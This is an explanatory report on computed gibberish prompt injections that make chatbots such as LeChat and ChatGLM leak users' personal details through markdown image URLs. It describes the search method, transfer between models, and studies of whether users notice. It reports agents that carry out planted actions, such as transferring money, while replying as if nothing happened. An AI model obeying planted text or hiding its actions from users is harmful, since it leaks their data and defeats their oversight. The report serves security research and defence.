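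A computer search picks the tokens in optimised gibberish for their effect on the model, and they need not mean anything to a person. The reviewer sees exactly the characters that the model receives, and they contain no encoded message, so extracting the text, counting the characters or trying every known encoding would reveal nothing more.

A reviewer can judge an unreadable prompt only by how odd it looks, and much of what honest users paste looks odd too. The reviewer also cannot tell a prompt that steals a phone number from one that does nothing.

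Gao and colleagues showed that the added text does not have to look odd. They ran a similar search using only variation selectors, and added the result to 50 harmful requests that four open-weight models were supposed to refuse. The requests looked unchanged on screen. The attack succeeded on 80 per cent of them with Llama 3.1 8B and on 98 to 100 per cent with the other three models. Randomly chosen selectors succeeded on at most 28 per cent, so most of the effect came from the search. These were jailbreaks of fairly small models, the newest from 2024, but they found that the method also worked for prompt injection. A reviewer who looked for a hidden message in the selectors would not find one, because the selectors do not encode any words.

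### When the reply looks normal

A user who can't judge the input text might still notice something wrong with the output. Alice, for example, got an empty reply, which was at least unusual. Many agents go on to finish the user's task, which leaves the user less to notice.

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and planted instructions in the material the agent would read. In one run, a user asked how much they had spent in March 2022. The agent, running on Qwen3-235B, added up the transactions, sent money to an account named by the attacker, and reported only the total. Given the same question, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B changed the user's password and said so at the start of its reply. The usual measure, attack success rate, is the share of attempts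 in which an attack reaches its goal. It counts these two runs equally, although only the second user would learn what had happened.

Lee and colleagues noticed that an agent's reply mostly describes whatever it did last. They designed an attack that leads the agent back to the user's request after it has carried out the planted one, and tried it 949 times on each of four models without defences. The attack succeeded in 32 to 55 per cent of attempts, and in 18 to 38 per cent of all attempts it succeeded and left no trace in the reply. Depending on the model, a user who read only the reply would therefore have missed between just under half and four fifths of the successful attacks. An older attack on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded about as often, but the reply mentioned the planted action more than nine times out of ten.

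GPT-4o decided which replies gave the attack away. Its judgement seems sound, since two people who checked 500 of the successful runs labelled 201 as leaving no trace, compared with GPT-4o's 198. However, the four target models date from 2025 or earlier, and each test ended after one reply. The user might still find out in a longer conversation, and some agents show their steps as they work.

A public competition produced similar results with stronger models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply did not reveal it. By that standard, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about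 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply also met the competition's conditions in roughly half of those, compared with about a quarter for Opus. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, which real attackers rarely can.

Most agents keep a record of their tool calls, which would expose such an attack, but Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complicated for users to check effectively. An assistant may also warn the user about planted text without being asked, but not reliably. In June 2026, testers for Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* gave each assistant a product page with a hidden instruction and asked what a buyer should know. One obeyed the instruction and three warned the user about it.

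### Whether people notice

Few studies have tested whether people spot planted text. The largest related study, Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), tested whether people notice that the agent they are working with has been manipulated. The 303 participants, who did not know the study was about security, each did three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs or answering emails. In five of the nine scenarios, the attack was an indirect prompt injection, such as a hidden note in a CV.

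Before the task, three quarters of the participants said they were confident they could spot problems with AI. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 8.6 per cent of those who had seen only a general warning at the start said yes or were unsure. Only 2.7 per cent of participants could explain what the attack had been. Technical expertise didn't help. Among those given the general warning, 6.8 per cent of the IT professionals noticed something, against 9.6 per cent of the others. Many people were absorbed in the task.

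A reminder beside every reply raised the rate to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the user when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25 per cent. The paper gives two conflicting sets of sizes for these groups, so the gain from warnings is less certain than the low rate without them. Even with the alert, three quarters of users noticed nothing, so any safeguard that asks a busy user to approve an agent's actions has poor prospects.

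People who are looking for planted text may do much better. *VerificAgent* (2025) describes a system in which an AI agent saves rules for later use and people check the rules before they become permanent. Of 60 attempts to plant a harmful rule, 13 got past the automatic checks. One was a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. The human reviewers found and removed all 13.

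Those reviewers had about the easiest job possible, since they only had to check short rules written in plain English. Li and colleagues' participants, like most people who use a chatbot, had other work to do and no reason to be suspicious. Neither the reviewers nor the participants had to decide whether a line of gibberish was safe.

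## How unreadable prompts are computed and why models obey them

The gibberish that Alice pasted into LeChat came from a program that swapped one token at a time and kept the swaps that made the model more likely to send her details to the attacker. Such a program needs only a way to score a text and a way to find a better one, not a theory of what the tokens mean to the model.

### Scoring a text

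Anyone who can run a model can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each of the answer's tokens. An attacker can therefore choose an answer first and then search for a text that makes it likely.

Fu and colleagues started with sample conversations between people and chatbots. For each one, they fixed the exact output they wanted, which was a tool call or a markdown image with details from that conversation in its web address. One version of the attack targeted keywords in 100 conversations. They let the model under attack choose the keywords, because it is easier to steer a model towards its own choice of keywords than towards someone else's. The other version targeted personal details in 24 conversations about matters such as job and visa applications, and they checked by hand which words were names, phone numbers and the like.

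They then searched for a single text that would make the wanted output likely after every one of the conversations. The score for a text, called the loss, is the average negative log probability of the wanted output:

loss(x) = −(1/N) × [log P(y₁ | c₁, x) + … + log P(y_N | c_N, x)]

Here x is the text, N is the number of conversations, c₁ is the first conversation and y₁ is the output the attacker wants after it. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or more. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the wanted output after every conversation.

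A tool call with a bracket missing usually does nothing, whereas a tool call with a digit missing from a phone number still leaks most of the number. The basic loss takes no account of this difference. Fu and colleagues therefore added a second term, which covers only the opening that all the wanted outputs share, such as the name of the tool and the attacker's web address:

total loss = loss + λ × loss on the shared opening

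The attacker chooses the weight λ. Suppose two candidate texts both give the wanted output a probability of 0.06, so the basic loss is 2.81 for both. With the first text, the model gets the opening right with probability 0.2 and then the details with probability 0.3. With the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. If λ is 1, the opening counts double and the totals are 4.42 and 3.32, so the search keeps the second text, with which the model gets the format right more often.

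### Finding a better text

An attacker who computes a picture can lower the loss gradually by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Tokens don't allow this, because there is nothing halfway between two words. To choose a single change by testing every possible swap, the attacker would have to run the model on every conversation about 1.3 million times, since a 40-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow that many swaps.

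Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed the shortcut for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss. A single gradient calculation estimates how much the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position in the text. The estimates are rough because they treat a jump between two tokens as a small step, so the program uses them only to draw up a shortlist. It tests a random selection from the shortlist on the model, makes the swap that gives the lowest actual loss, and starts again.

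An older method worked in much the same way but picked one position in advance and considered swaps only there. In tests that tried to make Llama 2 7B produce exact harmful sentences, considering all positions at once raised the success rate from 3 to 57 per cent.

A step with only two conversations shows how the program chooses. These are invented probabilities of the wanted output:

| | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Loss |
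|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.45 |
| With swap A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.41 |
| With swap B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 2.90 |

For the current text, the negative logarithms are 3.91 and 3.00, and their average is 3.45. Both swaps lower the loss, but A lowers it more, so the program makes swap A. Swap B gives a higher plain average of the probabilities, 0.155 against 0.09, but it makes success in the second conversation even less likely than before, and the logarithm heavily penalises a probability close to zero. This penalty suits an attacker who can't know what the victim will be talking about and needs one text that works in any conversation.

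In practice, Fu and colleagues saved time by calculating the loss on a random sample of the conversations at each step. They also kept a small pool of the best texts found so far. Most searches took less than a day, and those on the smaller models needed only one graphics card.

The gradient may matter less than its place in the method suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares the gradient-guided search with a version that proposes swaps at random. The target was an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in simulated office and messaging tasks from AgentDojo. Attacks found with random proposals succeeded about 33 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for those found with the gradient. The random version still needs the probability of the wanted output to choose between swaps,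 and products like LeChat don't reveal it, so an attacker can't run the search on every chatbot.

### Where the gibberish comes from

The loss has no term for readability, and the great majority of possible token sequences are gibberish. A search that starts from a row of exclamation marks, as Zou and colleagues' did, will therefore usually end in gibberish.

Fu and colleagues started their search from a rough plain-English version of the instruction, padded with punctuation marks that the program could replace. Their goal was so demanding that the search would almost never have made progress without this starting point. However, starting from plain English also tended to leave the instruction's purpose visible in the result.

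To hide the prompt's meaning, the researchers barred the program from swapping in English words, so it had to use fragments of other languages and unusual symbols. The resulting prompts were unreadable most of the time. When a prompt still revealed too much, the researchers replaced the telling words with punctuation and ran the search again from there. They also barred the model's reserved tokens, such as role markers, which would have caused unexpected behaviour in the real products.

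The finished prompts are less random than they look. The attacker's web address is still legible in every prompt that Fu and colleagues published, probably because the model has to copy it exactly. A few English words usually remain too. Barring English led the search to replace some of the others with foreign words that mean the same thing. One prompt for LeChat contains the Hindi word for "name", and one for GLM-4 contains the Chinese for "important". Fu and colleagues point out that a reader can make some sense of a prompt after learning what it does, but that this is hindsight.

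### Why a tool call is harder than "Sure"

Zou and colleagues designed their jailbreaks only to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, and let the model continue from there. They included the restatement because a text could make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. With this target, a text computed on 25 harmful requests worked on 84 of 100 others with Llama 2 7B.

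Fu and colleagues had to control the output through the end of the web address. The address differs from one conversation to the next, and a model wouldn't naturally complete a tool call after a good start, as it would a sentence.

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (James Zou, not the Andy Zou of the jailbreak study) (2024) searched for gibberish that would make a model produce a given text word for word. They tried this with 800 short texts from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful sentences, and found that longer texts were harder to produce. For texts of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91 per cent of the time on Vicuna 7B and 71 per cent on Llama 2 7B. For texts of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on Vicuna and less than 10 per cent on Llama 2. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the gibberish mainly influences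 the first few tokens of the answer, after which the model depends increasingly on what it has already written. When the target text was a string of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

A long web address full of somebody's details is an easier target than it looks from these figures, because the model doesn't have to produce it from nothing. The details are in the conversation, the attacker's address is in the prompt, and the tool's format is often in the system prompt. Hofer and colleagues make this point about their own attacks, which only have to steer the model towards using information already in its context.

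They also compared the two kinds of target, using injections with a plain-English command between two stretches of computed gibberish. Aiming the search at a sentence in which the agent agreed to carry out the command worked better than aiming it at the exact tool call. This leaves the tool call to the agent, which has descriptions of its tools and extensive training in using them. Fu and colleagues could not rely on this as easily, because they also wanted to hide the command.

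### What the model makes of the text

A search can find a working unreadable prompt only if one exists, and it isn't obvious why a model trained on human language should respond to scraps of it in an orderly way. Explanations differ mainly over how much of the effect comes from the recognisable words in the prompt.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that could replace ordinary, harmless prompts. For each of 100 prompts, they collected 100 answers from Vicuna 7B and searched for a text that made those answers as likely as possible. They also gave the answers to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. They compared the results using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two prompts lead to the same distribution of answers and grows as the distributions differ.

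In 92 per cent of cases, a search that started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt ended with gibberish that was closer to the original than the guess was. For a request to describe how stars form, the gibberish had a divergence of 4.4 from the original, compared with 16.3 for GPT-4's readable question. Melamed and colleagues had not restricted the vocabulary to make the results unreadable, and they also tried to make them more readable by rewarding fluent text or allowing only common English tokens. The resulting prompts looked less strange but were no closer to the originals.

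Many of these prompts contain a few words that obviously relate to the subject, but the strange tokens around them seem to matter too. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word. If most tokens were padding, most replacements should have made little difference, but replacing a token generally changed the answers more in the gibberish prompts than in the ordinary ones.

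Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They garbled short passages in such a way that two small models could still translate them back, then asked other models plain-English questions about them. Some passages described things that don't exist, so that a model could not answer from memory. Others were easy arithmetic problems. These are the average results for five models that had played no part in the garbling, including GPT-4o:

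| Passage | Correct answers about invented things | Correct answers to arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Original words shuffled, with symbols added | 54% | 27% |

Duan and colleagues argue that models pick the keywords out of the noise and infer how they belong together. They removed tokens one at a time and found that removing those from the original passage generally changed the model's internal state more than removing the others. As the model processed the question, this state also became more like the one produced by the original passage, so the question seems to help the model put the words back in order.

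The search started from the original words in shuffled order, and many of them remained at the end. When Duan and colleagues removed those words and barred the search from using them, the results were much worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can read badly damaged English, but it only weakly supports the idea that they have a private language. Models also answered more than half of the questions about invented things correctly from the shuffled passages without any search, which supports the same conclusion.

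The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, judging by Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They computed ten-token prompts that made a model continue with a particular sentence, and analysed 208 of them in detail for Pythia 6.9B. Then they tried deleting tokens, and replaced each remaining one in turn with 10,000 common tokens. They sorted the tokens by what happened:

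- The last token was almost always essential. It often linked naturally to the first word of the answer, as the end of an ordinary sentence would.
- The model ignored some tokens entirely. The search has to fill a fixed number of places, whether it needs them or not, and nearly three quarters of the prompts could lose at least one token.
- Keywords allowed few substitutes, usually with a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
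- Fillers allowed many unrelated substitutes, but deleting them changed the answer.

Fillers may explain why Melamed and colleagues found that nearly every token mattered. Replacing a filler with a placeholder can change the answer even though many other tokens would have worked just as well. The two studies also used different measures: Melamed and colleagues measured any shift in the distribution of answers, while Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the model's most likely continuation stayed the same.

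They then did the same to ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and found the same kinds of token. On average, they could delete 61 per cent of a sentence's tokens without changing the model's continuation. Gibberish seems to exploit the way a model processes all text, including ordinary prose. A person reading the same sentence would rely much more on its grammar.

Computed prompts can contain keywords that are related to the wanted text but don't appear in it. In the gibberish that Cherepanova and Zou computed for sentences from Wikipedia, tokens such as "wiki" were common, though none of the sentences contained them. Prompts for news headlines sometimes included "news" or "title". On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens appeared in the wanted text, and prompts with more shared tokens were no more successful. The search seems to have found associations that the models had learned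 from their training data, including what kind of document a sentence comes from.

Unreadable prompts are fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70 per cent of Cherepanova and Zou's successful prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97 per cent of those for Llama 2. Cherepanova and Zou's models had been through chat training, but most of Rakotonirina and colleagues' models had not. The prompts for the one exception, a version of OLMo trained to follow instructions, were also fragile. Only 27 per cent of them could lose a token and still work, compared with 60 to 86 per cent for the other models.

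Duan and colleagues' account seems to fit the LeChat and ChatGLM prompts best. Those prompts began as English instructions, and enough of the instructions remains, in English or in translation, for a model that is good at reading damaged text to understand them. But nobody has analyzed these prompts token by token, and the studies of how gibberish prompts work used small models and simple tasks, without tools or private data.

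A model that understands an unreadable prompt may also obey it because safety training covers requests that look like language and may not extend to text unlike anything the model met in training. Cherepanova and Zou propose this explanation for their results with Llama 2. Developers had trained Llama 2 to avoid producing harmful text, yet the search succeeded more often with harmful sentences than with harmless ones. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 55 per cent for harmful sentences and 40 per cent for sentences from Wikipedia. If the explanation is right, training a model to distrust planted commands could leave the same gap, since the examples would normally be readable.

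### From one model to another

Researchers call it transfer when a prompt computed on one model also works on another. Fu and colleagues computed their prompts on open-weight models from the makers of LeChat and ChatGLM, and the prompts transferred to those two chatbots. This result doesn't establish how well a prompt would transfer to a less closely related model.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues computed several jailbreak texts on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models, and tried them on commercial models. At least one of the texts worked for 87 per cent of harmful requests on GPT-3.5, 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2 and 47 per cent on GPT-4, but only 2 per cent on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, which may be why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable. As the search for a text continued, its success on other models rose and then fell,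 because the text became too closely fitted to the models it was computed on.

The harmless gibberish of Melamed and colleagues transferred even more easily. They tried 100 prompts computed on Vicuna 7B on other models, and GPT-4 rated how well each answer fitted the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 prompts, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Vicuna 7B got it for 71, so the prompts worked on some models at least as well as on the original. The requests were ones that any chatbot would answer, and a capable model could work out the question from the words that were left.

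How well a prompt transferred between models also depended on their size. Melamed and colleagues compared Pythia models of several sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. Prompts computed on a large model worked very well on smaller ones, but prompts computed on a small model worked less well on larger ones. Attackers normally have to go from small to large, because the models that fit on their graphics cards are usually smaller than the one the product runs.

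The most recent evidence, from Hofer and colleagues in June 2026, is much less favourable to attackers. They computed injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models without changing them. The injections had to make an agent take an action, such as sending an email, that the attacker wanted and the user had not requested. Some were computed for one particular task, others for a whole set of tasks at once. These are the success rates:

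| Model | Computed for one task | Computed for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The injections kept at least a third of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model nearly 60 times the size of the source model. They almost stopped working on models from other families, with Gemini as a partial exception. For an operator, a small open-weight model from the same family as the chatbot's own is therefore a much stronger warning sign than the existence of open-weight models in general.

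The test provides only limited evidence about unreadable prompts. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only with injections that had worked at least once on the source model, so the success rates are higher than they would be for untested injections. The command itself was in plain English, so models may sometimes have obeyed it regardless of the gibberish. On Qwen3-4B, a plain command alone succeeded in about a quarter of attempts in the messaging tasks and a fifth in the banking tasks, but almost never in the office and travel tasks. A prompt that hides its command, like those for LeChat, might do better or worse. All the injections also came from one small model, whereas Zou and colleagues had used several at once to improve transfer, and an attacker who did the same today might get further. The commercial models tested date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

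It is hard to tell why the attacks transferred so much less well to commercial models than in 2023, because several things had changed. The newer models had been trained against attacks of this kind, the gap in ability between source and target models was wider, and the injection arrived in a tool's output, which a model should not take instructions from. GPT-5 may well be better than Vicuna at reading a garbled instruction, but it was much less likely to follow one.

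If a chatbot has no similar open-weight model, the attacker could try to search on the product itself by sending it texts and studying the replies, as others have done for jailbreaks. Fu and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult when the goal is a tool call filled with details from the conversation, because without the gradient or the probabilities the attacker can hardly tell whether a failed text came close to working.

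Readable injections are easier to produce than gibberish. Hofer and colleagues also tested a method in which one language model writes readable injections and revises them based on the target's responses, without access to the target's parameters. On Qwen3-4B, these injections succeeded in about 45 per cent of attempts, nearly twice the rate for computed gibberish, and each search for a single task took less than half as long. Against GPT-5, they succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, but when the attacker ran four separate searches, at least one succeeded in 30 per cent of the combinations of user task and attack.

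## What the trials on LeChat and ChatGLM measured

Hofer and colleagues measured their success rates with simulated tasks and commands that a person could read. In 2024, Fu and colleagues had already tested unreadable prompts on LeChat and ChatGLM through the chatbots' public web pages. They also measured how much of a user's private information the chatbots leaked, which a success rate alone doesn't show.

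### Alice's cover letter

Alice, a job applicant, finds a gibberish prompt on a marketplace and pastes it into LeChat with her cover letter. The reply looks empty, but it is a markdown image whose address starts with the attacker's server, followed by her name, phone number, city and postcode, email address and job at a children's school, separated by slashes. Her browser sends these details to the attacker when it requests the image.

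Alice is invented, but LeChat's reply is real, and Fu and colleagues published a screenshot of the apparently empty answer along with the URL behind it. Because Alice's browser contacts the attacker's server directly, the attacker also learns her IP address, which identifies her internet connection. The measurements don't count this, so they slightly understate what an attacker gets.

### The test conversations

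A screenshot can show that the attack worked once, but not how often it works. To measure that, Fu and colleagues added the prompt to the end of real, recorded conversations between people and chatbots. They used two sets of conversations, neither of which had been used to compute the prompts.

The general set came from a public collection of about 53,000 conversations with ChatGPT from late 2022 and early 2023. Fu and colleagues picked 100, but the live products flagged two as harmful, which left 98. For this set, the prompts had to extract keywords. Willison points to a conversation about dividing customers into groups, which was one of those used to compute the prompts. The model had to produce an address ending in "Homogeneity", "Distinctiveness" and "Stability". An attacker who received those words would learn the topic of the conversation but not the user's identity.

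The personal set was much smaller, with 25 conversations from WildChat, a collection published in 2024. In each, someone asked for help with an application, such as one for a job or visa. Fu and colleagues filled in fake personal details where WildChat had blanked out the real ones. They then marked every detail that could help identify the person, such as a name, address or passport number, and found an average of 7.4 per conversation.

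The researchers computed the prompts on Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B, tested them on those models, and then tried the best ones on the live websites. A program operated the chat page and collected the replies. Each site allowed only about 35 test conversations a day, so the researchers ran each prompt once per conversation, whereas their local figures are averages of three runs. The limit also kept them from trying plain-English versions of the keyword prompts on the live sites, though they did try a plain-English version of the prompt for personal details.

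Each search produced ten candidate prompts, and the researchers reported the one that did best, apparently on these same test conversations, which makes the local figures a little too favourable. This matters less for judging the danger, because an attacker would also keep the best of ten.

### Format, precision and recall

Three measures describe the results:

- **Format correctness** is the share of conversations in which the reply contains a markdown image in exactly the right form, pointing to the attacker's server.
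- **Precision** is the share of the terms in the image's address that are genuine. In the general set, a genuine term is a word that appears in the conversation. In the personal set, it is one of the details that the researchers had marked.
- **Recall** is the share of the marked details that the address contains. The general set has no recall figure, because a conversation has no definite list of keywords.

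Suppose Alice's conversation contains eight personal details, and the address contains four of them plus the words "cover letter". Precision is four out of five, or 80 per cent, and recall is four out of eight, or 50 per cent. The words "cover letter" lower the precision even though the prompts for personal details are also meant to extract the subject of the conversation. Fu and colleagues therefore treat precision as a pessimistic estimate.

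Precision and recall cover only the replies in the correct format. A prompt that produced the correct format in just one of 25 conversations could score 100 per cent on both, so neither figure means much without the format score.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether the terms conveyed anything about the conversation, but they gave its judgements less weight because they found them unreliable.

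### Keywords from general conversations

| Chatbot | Prompt computed to extract | Correct format | Precision | Informative, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat | Keywords | 84.7% | 70.1% | 66.3% |
| LeChat | Personal details | 90.8% | 41.8% | 35.7% |
| ChatGLM | Keywords | 99.0% | 62.5% | 59.2% |

Both chatbots produced the image in most conversations, and ChatGLM failed to in only one of the 98. The terms in the address were less accurate than on the researchers' own machines, where the same keyword prompts had a precision of 87.2 per cent on Mistral-Nemo and 77.1 per cent on GLM-4-9B. Fu and colleagues call the decrease slight, though precision fell by about 17 percentage points for LeChat and 15 for ChatGLM. They think the chatbots' earlier replies caused it, because these often included code blocks, search results or plots, while the conversations used to create the prompts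 contained only plain text.

In the second row, the researchers used the prompt designed to extract personal details on conversations that mostly had none. LeChat still sent something in nine out of ten conversations, but fewer than half of the terms it sent came from the conversation. An attacker who spread this prompt widely would receive a lot of junk from users who had revealed nothing about themselves.

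When an attack failed, the chatbot usually printed a list of keywords without turning it into an image. Occasionally it wrote the image correctly but put it in a code block, which the chat window displays as text. A failed attack can therefore be more noticeable than a successful one, since the user may see their details listed in answer to a request they didn't understand.

### Personal details

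The results for the 25 conversations with personal data include two gibberish prompts for ChatGLM, labelled A and B here:

| Chatbot | Prompt | Correct format | Precision | Recall | Subject revealed, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat | Gibberish | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% | 88% |
| LeChat | Plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| ChatGLM | Gibberish A | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
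| ChatGLM | Gibberish B | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% | 88% |
| ChatGLM | Plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% | 100% |

With 25 conversations, each one counts for four percentage points. LeChat's 100 per cent is 25 out of 25, a result it would still get about one time in twenty if the true rate were 89 per cent. The gap between gibberish and plain English was 25 conversations to 11 on LeChat and 23 to 10 on ChatGLM with prompt B, which is far too wide to be chance.

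In the last column, the 100 per cent for the plain-English prompt on ChatGLM must have been calculated differently from the other figures. Only ten replies were in the correct format, and replies in the wrong format are supposed to count as revealing nothing, so the prompt could have scored at most 40 per cent. The 100 per cent probably covers only those ten replies.

Format correctness alone is a poor measure of harm. Prompt A made ChatGLM produce the image in 24 of 25 conversations, but the address always contained the same single term from the prompt. An evaluation that counted only images would have rated A slightly above B, although B extracted nearly two thirds of the personal details and A extracted none.

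An attacker could not have predicted this from the local tests either. On GLM-4-9B, A had a recall of 22.0 per cent against 16.8 per cent for B, and it also scored higher on format and precision. Fu and colleagues suspect that the live ChatGLM ran a much larger and rather different model. An attacker could still have found the better prompt by opening an account and trying both.

The LeChat prompt behaved much more predictably. Its precision was 79.8 per cent on Mistral-Nemo and 70.4 per cent on LeChat, and its recall was 47.0 and 41.2 per cent respectively.

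### How many details leave per conversation

A user or an operator will mostly want to know how much private information gets out when somebody submits such a prompt. Fu and colleagues don't report this directly, but their figures allow an estimate:

expected leak = format correctness × recall × details per conversation

| Chatbot | Prompt | Calculation | Details leaked per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
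| LeChat | Gibberish | 1.00 × 0.412 × 7.4 | 3.0 |
| LeChat | Plain English | 0.44 × 0.482 × 7.4 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM | Gibberish A | 0.96 × 0 × 7.4 | 0 |
| ChatGLM | Gibberish B | 0.92 × 0.630 × 7.4 | 4.3 |
| ChatGLM | Plain English | 0.40 × 0.481 × 7.4 | 1.4 |

By this estimate, the gibberish made LeChat leak about twice as much as plain English did and, with prompt B, made ChatGLM leak three times as much.

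The calculation uses 7.4 as the number of details in the conversations where the attack worked, although the attack may have worked more often in short conversations with few details, or in long ones with many. This matters most for plain English, because its recall figures come from only 11 and 10 conversations. The calculation also assumes that the browser loads every correctly formatted image. The researchers scored the text of the replies and did not report how many requests reached the server. The calculation gives every detail equal weight, including a city and a passport number.

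The estimate applies only to conversations like these 25, which the researchers chose because they contained personal data. A conversation about a pasta recipe, for example, would expose little personal data.

On LeChat, the gibberish prompt did better than the plain-English one only because it produced an image more often. When the plain-English prompt did produce an image, it leaked about 3.6 details, compared with 3.0 for the gibberish. On ChatGLM, prompt B produced images more often and also leaked more details per image, about 4.7 against 3.6. If a third of the terms in the image's address were personal details, the address held roughly 13 terms, compared with about four on LeChat, and the attacker would have to work out which ones were personal.

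The plain-English prompt was also a weak baseline. On Mistral-Nemo, it produced the right format in 40 per cent of runs. One of the searches on that model started from almost the same instruction, with added exclamation marks and a few misspellings, and this version produced the right format in 77 per cent of runs before the search had changed any tokens. Small changes in wording or punctuation can evidently make a large difference, so an attacker who tried several readable versions would probably have found one that beat the plain-English figures in these tables. Hofer and colleagues' later finding that readable injections can outperform computed ones is consistent with this.

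### The "nearly 80%" figure

The paper's abstract reports a "nearly 80% success rate in an end-to-end evaluation" for the LeChat attack, which became the best-known figure about it. In *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*, Cluley (2024) wrote on the security firm Bitdefender's blog that the technique had a nearly 80 per cent success rate at extracting personal data.

The "nearly 80%" in the paper's abstract matches the 79.8 per cent precision on Mistral-Nemo, which the researchers ran on their own machines. The same prompt had a precision of 70.4 per cent on LeChat. "End-to-end" suggests a test on the live product, and the introduction also connects the figure with LeChat, but the results don't support this. The revised version of 22 October 2024 still has "nearly 80%" in the abstract and 70.4 per cent in the results. In the live results for personal data on LeChat,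 the only number close to 80 is the precision of the plain-English prompt, which a person could write without a search.

The word "success" matters more than the ten-point difference, because readers would naturally take an 80 per cent success rate to be the share of users the attack works on or the share of a user's details it obtains, and precision measures neither. On LeChat, the prompt sent data from all 25 conversations, so reading the figure as a share of users understates the danger. The prompt obtained 41 per cent of the details, so reading the figure as a share of details makes the attack look about twice as thorough as it was.

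A security team that wants a single number for LeChat could use the figure of three details per conversation. An attack success rate depends on what counts as success. It is 100 per cent if the attacker only needs the chatbot to send something, and would be far lower if the attacker needed a complete set of details.

### Llama and pictures

Fu and colleagues also attacked their own agent, which ran on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Two gibberish prompts for extracting keywords produced a correct tool call in 79 and 82 per cent of runs, with a precision of about 90 per cent. They had computed these prompts on the same model, so the test did not measure whether the prompts transfer to other models. It does show that the method can work on a model several times the size of the other two, and with a different tool format.

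A plain-English instruction did almost as well on this agent, with the correct format in 72 per cent of runs and a precision of 92 per cent. The keyword prompts for Mistral-Nemo gave similar results, with the correct format in 86 per cent of runs for plain English and 90 per cent for the best gibberish. In these cases the search mainly made the prompt harder to understand. On GLM-4-9B, a plain-English request for a markdown image with keywords never worked, but the gibberish versions worked in 84 and 90 per cent of runs.

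The researchers tested the picture attack on PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters that accepts images. They started with six pictures, including a llama, several stock photographs and a plain white square, and adjusted the pixels until the model produced the wanted output. The pictures worked in 82 to 88 per cent of runs, and 73 to 86 per cent of the extracted words came from the conversation. The altered pixels look like noise, which was especially hard to spot in a photograph of doughnuts with dotted icing and a blurred background. These results come from a small model run locally, and they don't establish that a picture would have worked on a commercial chatbot.

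### Victims, pasting and newer models

Nobody lost any data in these trials, because the researchers supplied the conversations and owned the server. Cluley wrote in October 2024 that there was no evidence that criminals had used the technique. That is weak reassurance, since a victim would have seen an empty reply and had no reason to report it.

The trials also start when the user submits the prompt, so no participant had to decide whether to paste it. The expected harm from a prompt on a marketplace depends on how many people do paste it. Willison's point that people are easier to trick when they can't see a prompt's purpose is plausible for someone who has already found the prompt under a promising title, but a block of mixed scripts may also put people off. Going by the estimated leaks on LeChat, the gibberish would lose its advantage only if it put off nearly half of the people who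 would have pasted the readable version. A readable prompt with an explicit request for names and card numbers would presumably put off many people too.

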